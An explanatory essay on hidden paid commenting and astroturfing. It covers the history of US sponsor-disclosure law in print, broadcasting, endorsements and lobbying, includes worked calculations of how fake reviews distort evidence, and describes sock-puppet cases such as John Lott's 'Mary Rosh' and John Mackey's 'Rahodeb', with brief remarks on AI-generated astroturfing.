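# Undisclosed paid and biased commenting: how it has been handled, and what that suggests for AI-generated astroturfing

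## What hidden paid commenting is and why it misleads

Hidden paid commenting means publishing opinions that look independent but come from someone with a stake in the matter, or from people they have paid. For example, a hotel might write its own guest reviews, or a trade association might hire a firm to send a senator letters that appear to come from worried constituents. The practice often goes by several names because journalists, regulators and technology companies each developed their own terms for it.

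The broadest of those names is astroturfing, a 1980s pun on a brand of artificial grass. It means an organised campaign that hides its sponsor to look like independent public opinion. Scholars disagree about what the term covers. In *Inauthentic Authenticity*, Alloing, Fournier and colleagues (2026) collected 2,120 articles and conference papers that used the word, of which only 41 had it in the title and dealt solely with astroturfing. Some definitions covered only political campaigns, while others included bought reviews and click farms. The definitions had in common an intent to make grassroots support look larger than it is.

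Such campaigns have a few standard sources of comments. A sock puppet is a false online identity whose operator pretends to be a separate, independent person. A front group is an organisation that presents itself as a citizens' or consumers' body while an undisclosed interest funds or directs it. Friends of Glass, which Alloing and colleagues discuss, presents itself as a movement of European citizens who like glass bottles, but a public relations agency runs it for the bottle manufacturers' lobby. Software can also write or post comments. A bot is an account or script that posts or submits automatically, and it may only repeat one fixed message. A language model is an AI system trained on text that can write new text on request. A person can paste a model's text into a comment box by hand, and a bot can post sentences that a person wrote, so finding one of these tools does not prove that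 the other was used.

### Who is speaking, who is paying, and how many

A planted comment can mislead readers about who is speaking, who is paying, or how many people hold the view. These errors often occur together, but a remedy for one may not correct the others.

Some comments mislead readers about who is speaking. When a US government agency proposes a rule, it collects comments from the public in a file called a docket. Some of these comments are falsely attributed, meaning they carry the name of a person who did not write or approve them, or who does not exist. The name is false even though the argument may be sensible. Lawyers also call such comments "malattributed", as in *Responding to Mass, Computer-Generated, and Malattributed Comments* (2022).

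The speaker can also be a real person whose payer is hidden. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising in the United States, uses the term "material connection" for a tie between speaker and seller, such as pay, free goods, employment or kinship, that would change how readers weigh the opinion. The FTC's *Guides Concerning Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023) require the parties to disclose such a tie clearly if a significant minority of the audience would not know of it or expect it. A film star who praises a food in a television commercial need not mention the fee, because viewers assume there is one. A tennis player under contract to an eye clinic who praises it on a talk show must disclose the tie. So must an employee of a robot manufacturer who recommends the company's new robot on a hobbyists' forum.

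Hidden commenting can also mislead readers about how many people hold a view. One person can post under ten names, and anyone can buy followers. The FTC treats buying fake followers to impress potential clients as deceptive, even when nobody has endorsed anything. *Contextual Confidence and Generative AI* (2023) raises a similar concern about AI-written campaigns, in which many people seem to be offering their own opinions when a single actor may be behind all the messages. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025) calls the result "synthetic consensus".

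Hidden paid commenting can mislead even when the comments are true. Facebook uses the term "coordinated inauthentic behaviour" for groups of accounts that work together and mislead others about who they are, and it judges these accounts by their conduct, not their content. *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms* (Gleicher, 2019) justifies this approach on the grounds that most of what manipulation campaigns share is not provably false and would be acceptable political talk if it came from a genuine audience. Conversely, a politician who lies under his own name is not astroturfing. Earlier versions of the *Inauthentic Behavior* policy from Meta, Facebook's parent company, listed deception about identity, popularity and account ownership or control as separate offences. The current list is shorter and centres on the identity and origin of an audience or of the organisation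 an account represents.

### Organised, anonymous and assisted speech

A lot of lawful speech can look like astroturfing. Charities, unions and trade groups often give their members a template comment to send to an agency. When one group organises many comments this way, it is called a mass comment campaign, and it is lawful if the people named agreed to it. People can sincerely support what a letter says even if they didn't write it. Election campaigns do much the same on social media. The Columbia Journalism Review's *Facebook and the dilemma of coordinated inauthentic behavior* cites the researcher Shannon McGregor, who regards enlisting supporters for coordinated posts as routine campaigning.

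*Trend Alert* (2021) concerns a harder case, from a general election in India. A political organisation working in the background recruited supporters and asked them to post its messages, so that chosen topics would climb Twitter's list of trends. The study judges that the volunteers' support was real, unlike that of the workers whom Michael Bloomberg's presidential campaign hired in the United States to post for it. The volunteers were who they seemed to be, but an onlooker could wrongly assume that their posts were spontaneous, since a trending topic suggests that many people had the same thought at about the same time. Whether that counts as astroturfing depends on how openly the organiser worked, and the definition is probably least useful for settling cases like this.

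Withholding a name is different from hiding a payment. In April 1988, Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets she had written against a school tax at a public meeting in Westerville, Ohio. Some were signed only "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers". The state's elections commission fined her $100 under a law that required a name and address on election literature. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Comm'n* (1995), a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court held that the law violated the First Amendment, citing the Federalist Papers, which Madison, Hamilton and Jay signed "Publius".

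McIntyre's plural signature did, strictly speaking, overstate how many people were involved, since she acted alone except for her son and a friend, who put some leaflets on windscreens. But nobody had paid her, and readers can see that a leaflet has no author's name and discount it accordingly. They have no such cue with a sock puppet, because it appears to be a real, separate person.

The Court also distinguished between making a campaign report its spending and making a person sign her opinions. Spending reports reveal far less about a person and serve a stronger public interest, preventing corruption in candidate elections. Justice Ginsburg added in a concurrence that a state might, in larger circumstances, require a speaker to disclose its interest by disclosing its identity. American law therefore leaves more room for requiring disclosure of payment than for requiring speakers to identify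 themselves.

Using a language model as a writing aid can be honest. Someone with a broken dishwasher and poor English might ask one to turn rough notes into a readable complaint. The complaint still reports a real customer's experience, and no hidden party has paid for it. The FTC's guides similarly allow advertisers to reword an endorsement, as long as it reflects the endorser's honest opinion and the new wording does not distort it. It would be astroturfing if the customer asked the model for forty complaints from forty invented neighbours.

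Sponsor disclosure, which identifies who paid for or arranged a message, is easy to confuse with machine disclosure, which identifies a message that software wrote or posted. A note saying "written with AI" would be equally accurate on the dishwasher complaint and on a review that the manufacturer had a model invent, so it would not help a shopper tell them apart.

### What five good reviews are worth

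A few honest reviews can be strong evidence of a product's quality. Suppose a product is as likely to be good as bad, and an honest buyer's review is positive with probability 0.8 if the product is good and 0.4 if it is bad, since some people are easily pleased. By Bayes' rule, each honest positive review then doubles the odds that the product is good (0.8 ÷ 0.4 = 2). Five independent positive reviews multiply the odds by 2⁵, from 1:1 to 32:1, which is a probability of 32/33, or about 97%.

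If the seller wrote all five reviews, and would have written them whether the product was good or bad, the reviews are equally likely in both cases and do not change the odds that the product is good. A shopper who believes them will put the chance that it is good at 97%, when it should still be 50%.

| Who wrote the five positive reviews | Odds that the product is good | Probability |
|---|---|---|
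| Five independent honest buyers | 32 to 1 | 97% |
| One honest buyer under five names | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| The seller, who would have written them in any case | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Unknown; each has a 30% chance of being a planted positive | about 7.2 to 1 | 88% |

The buyer who posts under five names is sincere and unpaid. The reviews mislead only about how many people wrote them, which leads the shopper to count one piece of evidence five times.

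The last row concerns shoppers who know that some reviews are fake but cannot tell which. A review is now positive with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.86 if the product is good, and 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.58 if it is bad. The ratio drops from 2 to about 1.48, so five positive reviews multiply the odds by only 7.2. These shoppers are not fooled, but they get less information from each review. This also hurts the honest seller of a good product, who would need nine positive reviews to bring them back to 97%. In one respect the calculation understates the harm, because it assumes that good and bad sellers cheat equally often. If only the sellers of bad products planted reviews, at the same 30% rate, five positive reviews would take a shopper to about 83%.

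All the fake reviews in this example are positive, so they make only positive reviews less informative. Fake complaints would do the same to real complaints, and the FTC's guides include the case of an exterminator who buys negative reviews of rival firms.

Experiments suggest that readers are poor at checking whether comments are independent. *Inferring the Popularity of an Opinion From Its Familiarity* (Weaver, Garcia and colleagues, 2007) reports an experiment in which 177 students read comments from a supposed focus group of New Jersey homeowners about preserving open space, an issue invented for the study. Students who read one favourable comment guessed that 57% of the state's homeowners agreed. Those who read three comments from three people guessed 72%, and those who read the same three comments from one man guessed 66%. One man repeating himself therefore produced about three-fifths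 of the increase that three people did. The pattern held among students who correctly remembered how many people had spoken, so forgetfulness does not explain it.

Later work on expert opinion is more mixed. In the four experiments of *The Illusion of Consensus*, participants were as confident in a conclusion that traced back to one source as in one that rested on several independent sources. Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues, in *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus*, suspected that earlier studies had used too few repetitions. They showed people up to ten mock social media posts in favour of genetically modified crops, citing either a different expert each time or the same expert throughout. The first few posts raised confidence by similar amounts in both groups. After that, confidence kept rising only in the group that saw new experts. A second experiment with posts against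 the crops found the same pattern. So people can learn to discount repetition from a single source, but these participants saw the expert's name on every post, and sock puppet operators hide the common source by using different names.

### The remedies, and when a penalty deters

Legislators, regulators and platforms have tried six main remedies, often in combination.

- Disclosure rules let the paid opinion stand and make the speaker or sponsor reveal the tie.
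- Outright bans forbid a practice, such as selling fake reviews, whatever label it carries.
- Identity checks make a commenter show that he or she is a real and distinct person.
- Removal takes down the comments or the accounts behind them.
- Exposure tells the public who ran a campaign.
- Penalties include fines, damages and expulsion from a platform.

The review calculation helps explain why disclosure is only sometimes enough. A reviewer who got a free product but could safely have criticised it still tells the reader something, and a clear note about the gift lets the reader adjust for it. If the review had to be positive, it gives the reader no evidence to adjust, and the FTC regards disclosure as insufficient. The same applies to a website that sells places in its product rankings. Even when every incentivised review carries a proper notice, those reviews can still raise the average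 star rating, which shoppers see without a notice.

Platforms have relied more on removal and exposure. Gleicher reported that Facebook had taken down more than 50 networks in the year to October 2019, and announced regular public reports of its findings. But Facebook's definition of coordinated inauthentic behaviour requires fake accounts, so many deceptive efforts fall outside it, as the Columbia Journalism Review noted.

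Whether any of this discourages the next campaign depends on a simple condition. For a sponsor who cares only about money, a penalty deters if

*p* × *F* > *G*,

where *p* is the chance of suffering the penalty, *F* is its size and *G* is what the sponsor gains from the deception. If planted reviews bring in $20,000 and the chance of a penalty is 1 in 100, the penalty has to exceed $2 million. A chance that low is easy to reach, because someone must notice the campaign, trace it to the sponsor and then act. With probabilities of 20%, 25% and 20% for those steps, *p* is exactly 1%.

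The other remedies affect the same inequality. Quick removal reduces *G* because a review can't increase sales if nobody reads it. Identity checks also reduce *G* by making each extra identity more expensive, while cheap machine-written text raises it by cutting the sponsor's costs. Exposure adds lost reputation to *F*, but only for a sponsor with a reputation to lose. Bell Canada, for example, paid a fine for encouraging employees in 2014 to post favourable reviews of its apps without making its own role known. An anonymous seller who can close one account and open another faces a much smaller *F*, whatever penalty the law sets. This is a practical reason to pursue intermediaries too. The FTC guides extend potential liability to advertising agencies, review brokers and reputation management companies, and a broker who serves hundreds of sellers is easier to find than each of its customers.

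## The first disclosure rules: newspapers, broadcasting and lobbying, 1912–1995

The first US federal rule on paid material presented as news placed the duty to disclose on an intermediary, the newspaper that printed it. In the late nineteenth century, American papers sold "reading notices", advertisements written and typeset as news. The Star Tribune's *March 18, 1910* (2010) reprints one from the Minneapolis Morning Tribune. It begins with a report of a message in a bottle that had floated for 33 years and ends by promoting a bottle of Golden Grain Belt beer.

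Petty (2013), in *From puffery to penalties*, dates reading notices, which were advertisements disguised as news, to about 1879, when cheaper postage and better printing let newspapers and magazines circulate nationally. Advertisers evidently valued the disguise, because they paid more for reading notices than for ordinary advertisements, in one case twice as much. Reading notices supplied most publishers with most of their advertising revenue.

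### The 1912 Act and the postal subsidy

The government was at first more concerned about abuse of a postal subsidy than about deceived readers. Congress had given periodicals a very low "second-class" postal rate to spread news. Publications designed primarily for advertising did not qualify, but disguising their advertisements helped them get the rate anyway. By 1905 the Post Office had 40 clerks reviewing publications and answering questions. In 1906 a senior official estimated that more than 60% of the newspapers and up to 80% of the magazines receiving the subsidy were not entitled to it.

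The Newspaper Publicity Act of 1912 required publishers to mark as "advertisement" any editorial or other reading matter that they had accepted money or anything else of value to print, or face a fine of $50 to $500. Twice a year, they also had to file and print a sworn statement naming their editors, owners and principal creditors.

In *Lewis Publishing Co. v. Morgan* (1913), two New York publishers argued before the U.S. Supreme Court that the 1912 Act regulated journalism under the guise of a postal rule, and that the Post Office itself had protested against it. The Court upheld the Act as a condition on a privilege, the low second-class mail rate. By the government's figures, second-class mail lost $70 million a year, and the rate for letters was eighty times higher. The Court reasoned that Congress could attach conditions to a subsidy of that size if they served its purpose of spreading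 knowledge of current events, and that readers were better informed if they knew which items someone had paid for. A publisher who refused to comply could still use the mail at ordinary rates.

*Lewis* does not establish that a legislature may order every publisher who takes money to disclose it. The Court stressed that it was not considering any general regulation of what newspapers print, and it declined to endorse the government's broader claim that Congress could exclude whatever it liked from the mail.

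Enforcement was modest. The Post Office could not read 26,000 publications, so it followed up complaints, mostly from competitors, and then had to judge whether the item had real news value. But many publishers announced that they would stop printing reading notices, and Petty says the law gave them an excuse to refuse large advertisers who wanted free praise in the news columns. The Star Tribune describes disguised advertisements as common in some papers until about 1915. That fits the timing of the Act, but a rough date can't show how much of the decline the Act caused. Papers that complied told readers only that someone had paid for an item.

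### Naming the sponsor on the air

Radio law took the opposite approach, requiring stations to name the payer but not to label the broadcast as advertising. *Unmasking Hidden Commercials in Broadcasting* (Kielbowicz and Lawson, 2004) traces how Congress adapted the postal rule for the Radio Act of 1927. A station that received payment for a broadcast had to announce that a named person or company had "paid for or furnished" it. Representative Emanuel Celler tried to require the word "advertising" as well, but failed. The Communications Act of 1934 kept the rule almost unchanged as section 317. The rationale was similar to that of the 1912 Act, because broadcasters used the public airwaves under licence much as publishers used subsidised mail.

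For almost twenty years regulators hardly needed the rule, because companies that paid for entertainment programmes wanted listeners to know it and often put their names in the title. Groups promoting political ideas had more reason to hide their involvement. In the 1940s the National Association of Manufacturers (NAM), a business lobby, supplied programmes that some stations broadcast without naming the source. Other programmes came from a "Citizens Committee" or "Civic League", with no explanation of who they were.

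The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses broadcasters, responded with stricter rules in December 1944. For programmes on politics or public controversies, a station had to name whoever supplied the material, even if the supplier had given only a script or a recording. If a committee was behind the programme, the station had to keep the names of the committee's leaders in its public file. If the station knew that an agent had bought the time for someone else, it had to name that other party. In 1946 the FCC also advised stations to investigate when a speaker bought more airtime than he seemed able to afford.

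A labour dispute at Kohler, a maker of bathroom fixtures, tested these rules. NAM paid a Washington television station to produce hour-long daily summaries of Senate hearings on the strike, covering them from the employers' side. It offered the films to other stations for $475, then gave them away when stations would not pay. The accompanying script credited the Washington station but did not mention NAM. Between 1958 and 1960 the FCC issued decisions involving at least 28 stations, and faulted even those that had only relayed another station's broadcast. It then found that none had broken the rules wilfully and put a note in their licence files.

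In terms of the deterrence condition *p* × *F* > *G*, the stations had a fair chance of being caught (*p*) but faced almost no penalty (*F*). NAM had even less to fear, because section 317 applied only to broadcasters.

### Payola and the chain of payment

Payola is a secret payment to get something played or promoted, most famously a record on the radio. It became a national scandal in 1959, when a House subcommittee investigating rigged television quiz shows received a letter about bribery in music broadcasting. Witnesses described record promoters paying disc jockeys from a few dollars to hundreds of dollars per song, and some disc jockeys more than doubled their salaries this way. There was payola in television too, where a department store had paid $10,000 to a producer of *The $64,000 Question* to have one of its employees appear as a contestant and mention the store.

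Many station managers said they had not known what their employees or outside producers were accepting. The FCC first tried a stricter reading of the old law, giving notice in March 1960 that even free records and props required a sponsorship announcement. Broadcasters protested that music programmes would become a string of credits, and the FCC received about 500 official comments. At the industry's convention a month later, five commissioners gave four competing interpretations of the notice.

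Congress overruled the FCC that September, using language that a House committee had worked out with the industry's lawyers. Stations could now use free records and props without an announcement, as long as any mention on air was "reasonably related" to that use. In the committee's example, a manufacturer donated a refrigerator as a game-show prize. The host could give its brand and capacity, but the station had to disclose the sponsor if the host urged viewers to buy one.

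The same amendments extended the duty to people outside the station. Suppose a manufacturer gives a comedy writer a case of whisky for working its product into a sketch. Under the new section 508, both must disclose the arrangement. The writer tells the producer, the producer tells the station, and the station announces it. Stations must use "reasonable diligence" to ask their employees and suppliers about such deals. Anyone who hides a payment risks a fine of up to $10,000 and a year in prison. The FCC notes that the Department of Justice handles violations because these penalties are criminal.

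Section 508 dealt with a weakness of the earlier rules, since the business that publishes a message may be several steps removed from the payment. But it did not cover hidden interests that involved no payment. Dick Clark, the host of *American Bandstand*, had stakes in music publishers, record companies and a record-pressing plant. He told Congress that he took no money from outside firms to promote songs, but he earned money when the songs he played became popular, which gave him a similar reason to favour them.

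In 1961 the FCC proposed that broadcasters disclose their own financial interests in what they promoted. Industry lawyers asked whether a station that aired a comedian's telephone routine would have to announce that its janitor owned shares in AT&T. The objection was exaggerated, but the rule would have burdened stations with tracking the changing investments of owners and staff. The proposal failed, so the reforms never covered the conflict of interest that had made Clark the scandal's most famous witness.

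Kielbowicz and Lawson conclude that sponsor identification did little to limit commercial promotion and was never meant to. The rule was supposed to tell people when someone was trying to persuade them, and who. The legislative record shows how thoroughly broadcasters shaped the exemptions, but contains little evidence of how many listeners noticed the announcements or judged a programme differently because of them.

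### Paid praise and the Endorsement Guides

Advertisers had long passed off bought or invented praise as the word of ordinary customers. In the early 1900s, brokers offered patent-medicine companies testimonial letters at a few dollars a thousand. One stomach remedy came with a ready-made newspaper advertisement headed "Old _____ Resident Given Up by Physicians", and each editor filled in the name of his town.

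The FTC took up testimonials in the 1920s. American Tobacco had published statements by actresses who did not smoke but said Lucky Strike cigarettes kept them slender. In a 1929 settlement, the company promised to use only genuine endorsements and to disclose when it had paid for them. The FTC then ordered the maker of Cutex beauty products to disclose its payments too, but a federal appeals court overturned that order in 1932. The judges doubted that consumers were gullible enough to think such testimonials were unpaid.

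After that defeat, the FTC pursued hidden payments only where an advertisement falsely suggested that the endorser had not been paid. In 1960, for example, it acted against Procter & Gamble for claiming that appliance manufacturers had chosen to supply samples of Tide detergent with their machines, when the company had paid them to do so.

The FTC accepted the court's point about expectations and built on it in the Endorsement Guides, which it proposed in 1972 and again in 1975 before issuing the detailed version in 1980. As in the current version, a celebrity did not have to disclose a fee that the audience would expect. The FTC presumed that ordinary consumers were unpaid, so an advertiser who gave one any material benefit had to disclose it. The former astronaut Gordon Cooper fell between these cases, because viewers might expect him to receive a fee, but he earned a commission on every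 unit sold. A 1979 settlement required him to disclose the commission.

If an advertisement claimed that the endorser used the product, the guides required the claim to be true. They allowed an advertiser to feature an exceptionally successful customer if it added a disclaimer that the results were not typical, but the FTC removed this safe harbour in its 2009 revision.

The guides were a weak deterrent. They explained how the FTC would apply the general ban on deceptive practices, and breaking them carried no automatic fine. The agency usually let companies settle such cases by promising to stop, without admitting wrongdoing, so a serious penalty often came only for a second offence. Reader's Digest agreed in 1971 to stop mailing sweepstakes offers that looked like cheques, but kept sending them. In 1981 an appeals court upheld a $1.75 million penalty against it for breaking the agreement.

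### Agents of foreign principals

The Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938 grew out of a House inquiry into Nazi propaganda, which had found American publicists working for German interests. It applies to people in the United States who act at the order or request of a "foreign principal", or under its direction or control. The term covers foreign governments, political parties and companies, and individuals abroad. Agents must register only if they also carry out political activities or public relations for the principal, raise or spend money for it, or represent it before US officials.

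Such agents must register with the Justice Department within ten days and report their contracts, payments and activities. The law exempts diplomats, ordinary private trade and genuine religious, academic or artistic work, among other things. In 1995 Congress added an exemption for many agents of private foreign clients who register as lobbyists instead.

The labelling duty dates from amendments passed in 1942. When agents distribute informational material for a foreign principal, they must include a conspicuous statement that names both parties and says that more information is on file with the Justice Department. The statute originally called this material "political propaganda". In *Meese v. Keene* (1987), a California state senator objected that the term would damage his reputation if he showed three Canadian films about nuclear war and acid rain. The Supreme Court upheld the term's use,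 reasoning that the law let anyone see the films and added information about where they came from. Congress replaced the term with the milder "informational materials" in 1995.

The label is unusually informative because it identifies both the messenger and the party behind the message. But it depends on agents registering and telling the truth. George Sylvester Viereck registered as an American correspondent for a Munich newspaper but left out his work for a publishing house that issued pro-German books. In 1943 the Supreme Court reversed his conviction, holding that the original Act had required him to report only what he did as an agent. Kielbowicz and Lawson report that in 1962 the FCC warned broadcasters that some had shown films sponsored by foreign governments without mentioning the sponsor. Prosecutors may also be unable to arrest an operator who works entirely from abroad.

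### Front groups and generated mail

Domestic political campaigns faced no comparable rule. The word "astroturfing" comes from an attempt to influence Congress. In 1985 Senator Lloyd Bentsen of Texas received many letters opposing his plan to raise taxes on alcohol. He reportedly answered that "a fellow from Texas can tell the difference between grass roots and Astroturf". Alloing and colleagues are not sure that the story is accurate. It is also unclear from the story whether the alcohol lobby wrote the letters itself, paid someone else to write them, or supplied a text for citizens to sign. In that last case, if the citizens agreed with what they signed, this was a lawful mass comment campaign.

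Astroturfing was practised before it had that name. In the 1950s a group of eastern railroads hired a public relations firm to turn the public and state legislators against the trucking industry, partly through material that seemed to come from independent citizens and civic groups. In 1957 a trial judge found that the railroads had violated section 317 by disguising their sponsorship of television programmes, and held the wider campaign illegal under antitrust law. The Supreme Court disapproved of the deception but reversed the antitrust ruling in 1961, holding that antitrust law did not apply to a campaign to influence legislation.

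Internal tobacco industry documents, made public through later litigation, show how a company could build such a group from scratch. In 1993 Philip Morris wanted to discredit an Environmental Protection Agency report that classified second-hand smoke as a human carcinogen. Its public relations firm, APCO, planned a national coalition against "junk science" that would also discuss subjects such as global warming and nuclear waste, so that tobacco would not stand out. The Advancement of Sound Science Coalition opened that year, chaired by a former governor of New Mexico. APCO advised launching it away from the largest media markets, where reporters would be more likely to challenge its message. Some members probably did worry about bad science, but someone who read about the coalition in a local newspaper had no way to know that a cigarette company had started it.

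### Why lobbying law missed paid grassroots campaigns

The Federal Regulation of Lobbying Act of 1946 might have exposed such sponsors. It required people who raised or spent money to influence Congress, "directly or indirectly", to report the money. In *United States v. Harriss* (1954), prosecutors accused a group with interests in farm prices of failing to report, among other things, the cost of a campaign to get people to write to Congress. The defendants argued that the Act was too vague to enforce and violated the First Amendment.

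The Supreme Court upheld the Act by reading it narrowly. Under its reading, the Act applied only to people who solicited, collected or received money, had influencing legislation as a main purpose, and intended to do so by communicating directly with members of Congress. The Court was sympathetic to disclosure, warning of special interests "masquerading as proponents of the public weal", and counted an "artificially stimulated letter campaign" among the direct pressures Congress wanted to reveal. But the Act did not cover efforts to change public opinion, or organisations that could say lobbying was not a main purpose. Compliance was poor even among conventional lobbyists. In 1991 congressional auditors found that almost 10,000 of the 13,500 people and organisations in a directory of Washington representatives had not registered.

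The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 replaced that system with clearer thresholds and a definition of lobbying that excluded most paid grassroots work. A lobbyist is someone paid to contact certain officials, and background work counts only if it supports such contacts. A firm that is paid only to persuade voters to telephone their senators is therefore not covered. A bill that would have covered some grassroots spending died in the Senate in 1994 after religious and conservative groups objected that it threatened their own organising.

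Reformers tried again in 2007 with Section 220 of a Senate ethics bill, which would have made firms register if clients paid them at least $25,000 in a quarter to stimulate grassroots lobbying. It exempted an organisation's appeals to its own members. The American Civil Liberties Union joined conservative groups in opposing it, arguing that reporting duties would burden the right to petition the government. The Senate voted 55 to 43 to remove the section, and the law Congress passed later that year did not restore it. Although a company usually leaves a public record when it pays a lobbyist to visit a senator, it may therefore leave none when it pays a separate firm to generate a thousand telephone calls to that senator.

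### The case for anonymity

Some resistance to such rules rested on a serious constitutional argument. In *Talley v. California* (1960), the Supreme Court considered a Los Angeles ordinance that banned handbills without the names and addresses of the people who had written, printed and distributed them. Manuel Talley had handed out leaflets urging a boycott of businesses that sold the goods of employers who discriminated against minority workers. The leaflets named an organisation but not him, and a court fined him $10. The Supreme Court struck down the ordinance, observing that persecuted groups had often been able to criticise their oppressors only anonymously. The city said it needed names to trace those responsible for fraud, false advertising and libel. The Court replied that the ordinance covered every handbill, and it left open whether a narrower rule aimed at those wrongs would be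 valid. Three dissenting justices noted that Talley had offered no evidence that disclosure would harm him.

*McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission*, the 1995 case about Margaret McIntyre's school-tax leaflets, rested on more than fear of reprisals. The Court reasoned that an author may also want readers to judge an argument without prejudice against the person making it, and it treated the decision to omit a name as part of the author's control over the text. Ohio said that voters needed to know who had written a leaflet. The majority answered that an unknown private citizen's name would tell voters little, and that Ohio could punish false statements directly without forcing people who made true ones to identify themselves. Justice Scalia, in dissent, thought that signatures made people more careful and honest, and pointed out that almost every state had a similar law.

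These arguments are much weaker for a seller. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a state may require factual, uncontroversial disclosures in commercial advertising if they are reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome. The lawyer in that case had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. He had little constitutional interest in withholding that fact. A manufacturer posing as a satisfied customer has no better claim, because buyers would judge the praise differently if they knew who wrote it.

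Paid political persuasion is harder to classify, because the message is political even when the messenger is paid. *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988) comes closest to addressing this. North Carolina required professional fundraisers to tell potential donors what share of their past collections had reached charities. The Supreme Court struck down that requirement as a burden on protected speech, but said in a footnote that the state could still make fundraisers disclose their professional status. Section 220 would have required less disclosure at the point of contact. The hired firm would have filed reports with Congress, and the voters it recruited could have written their letters without disclosing anything.

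## Sock puppets, fake blogs and paid Wikipedia editing, 1999–2015

The disclosure rules for print and broadcasting depended on a publisher or station that could ask who was paying. By the late 1990s anyone could use an invented name to praise a company on a stock-market message board or review a book on Amazon, without going through an editor. Some of the best-known early sock puppets belonged to authors and executives promoting or defending their own work, and disclosure rules exposed none of them.

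### How authors and executives were found out

The economist John Lott, whose book *More Guns, Less Crime* argues that letting people carry concealed weapons reduces crime, spent about three years defending himself online as "Mary Rosh". Rosh claimed to be a former student and called him the best professor she had ever had. In early 2003, when bloggers were discussing whether a survey of 2,424 households that Lott had cited ever took place, Rosh scolded them for linking to the dispute without calling Lott first. Julian Sanchez, one of those bloggers, recalls in Reason's *The Mystery of Mary Rosh* that this sounded odd because Lott had made the same complaint in e-mails. Sanchez checked the IP address on Rosh's comment, a number that identifies an internet connection, and found that it matched the one on an e-mail Lott had sent from home.

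Lott confessed and said the name combined the first two letters of his four sons' names. Morin's *Scholar Invents Fan To Answer His Critics* reports that he also acknowledged that his 13-year-old son had posted a five-star Amazon review of the book signed "Maryrosh". The American Enterprise Institute, the think tank that employed him, declined to comment, and he was still a resident scholar there when Sanchez wrote about the affair. Media Matters' *Pro-gun researcher John Lott called out during congressional hearing using fake persona* recounts that when a questioner at a later congressional hearing read out Rosh's praise, Lott answered that someone else in his family had written it. In 2003, however, he had told Morin of the same passage, "I'm sure I did that."

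In February 2004 a software fault on Amazon's Canadian site replaced labels such as "a reader from" some city with the reviewers' real names. The names revealed that several authors, including the novelist John Rechy, had written glowing reviews of their own books. Amazon took a week to fix what it called "an unfortunate error", according to AP's *Who Are These "Anonymous" Reviewers?!* (2004). The Irish Times' *Self-praise gets writers in a tangle on the Net* explains that the fault exposed anonymous book reviewers from Amazon's sites worldwide. It therefore caught even careful authors whom a suspicious reader could not have identified.

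John Mackey, the chief executive of the grocery chain Whole Foods, posted on Yahoo's financial message boards throughout this period as "Rahodeb", which Fortt (2007), in *Ripping up the rules of online behavior*, took to be a scrambled version of his wife's name, Deborah. He praised Whole Foods' results and criticised the management of a rival, Wild Oats. In July 2007 the FTC, which was trying to stop Whole Foods from buying Wild Oats, revealed the posts in a court filing. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, then opened an informal inquiry. ABA Journal's *SEC Probes Whole Foods CEO's Posts* said the inquiry would probably examine whether Mackey had contradicted the company's earlier statements, been too optimistic about its finances or disclosed information selectively.

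The SEC's inquiry ended without enforcement action, and the board continued to support Mackey. In Whole Foods Market's *Back To Blogging*, he apologised for what he called a mistake of judgment, not of ethics. He had written more than 1,400 posts over eight years, almost all of them replies, on boards where everyone used a screen name. He said he had used only public information and had stopped posting five months before the two companies began to discuss a sale. He also argued that Rahodeb could not have moved a share price, because other users saw him as one anonymous enthusiast among hundreds. That may be true, but it was also the deception, because readers who expected screen names had no reason to expect that one praising Whole Foods belonged to its chief executive.

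The historian Orlando Figes, who taught at Birkbeck College, faced heavier consequences. In April 2010 the Times Literary Supplement (TLS) drew attention to an Amazon reviewer called "Historian", also known as "orlando-birkbeck", who had savaged books by Rachel Polonsky and Robert Service and praised Figes's *The Whisperers*. According to *British historian Orlando Figes admits to anonymously trashing competitors’ work online* in Maclean's, Polonsky had found the second name by clicking on Historian's profile. The same reviewer had attacked a book by Kate Summerscale that had beaten *The Whisperers* to a prize.

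In an e-mail to fellow historians, Figes denied writing the reviews. His lawyer threatened Service with a libel action and demanded damages from the TLS, according to the NZ Herald. A statement followed that his wife had written the reviews, and a week later Figes admitted that he had. 5RB's *Amazon reviews case settles* reports that Figes and his wife agreed to pay undisclosed damages and legal costs. In his apology, Figes said the costs included those of a computer expert, and he promised not to review the two historians' books anonymously again. The complaint he settled concerned the e-mail, so the cover-up may have cost him more than the reviews did.

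Companies could also conceal their role by paying bloggers. In 2006 a blog called "Wal-Marting Across America" followed a couple driving a recreational vehicle around the United States and sleeping in Wal-Mart car parks. The journey was real, but Working Families for Wal-Mart, a front group funded by the retailer, had paid for it. BusinessWeek revealed the arrangement that October. One traveller, Laura St. Claire, had a brother at Edelman, Wal-Mart's public relations firm, and the other, Jim Thresher, was a staff photographer at the Washington Post, according to MarketingProfs' *Social Media Strike Two for Edelman PR and Wal-Mart*. Ryan (2006), in *Wal-Mart PR firm pulls fake blog stunt, and runs for cover*, reported that Richard Edelman, the firm's head, accepted full responsibility on its behalf. Thresher agreed to repay $2,200 in travel costs, according to PR Watch's *Front Group's Fake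 Blog Just One of Wal-Mart's Recent Woes*.

Investigators started from small slips, except in cases exposed by a leak. Lott reused his own arguments and his home connection, and Figes chose a user name that contained his first name and his college. Motive also narrowed the search, since few people had reason to attack Polonsky, Service and Summerscale while recommending *The Whisperers*. Motive is less useful for finding a hired writer with many clients, because each review benefits a different client. These cases also cannot show how many sock puppets escaped notice, since we know only about operators who made a mistake, provoked a determined opponent or had bad luck.

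### The FTC and word-of-mouth marketing

The FTC first addressed the commercial version after Commercial Alert, a watchdog group, complained about companies that rewarded people for recommending products to their acquaintances. The complaint's targets included Tremor, a Procter & Gamble programme that enlisted teenagers. In December 2006 the FTC's staff replied that such marketing could be deceptive, because people trust a recommendation more when they assume the speaker is independent of the marketer. PR Watch's *Buzz Marketers Told to Disclose* reported that the staff refused to review the whole industry but said they would consider cases individually.

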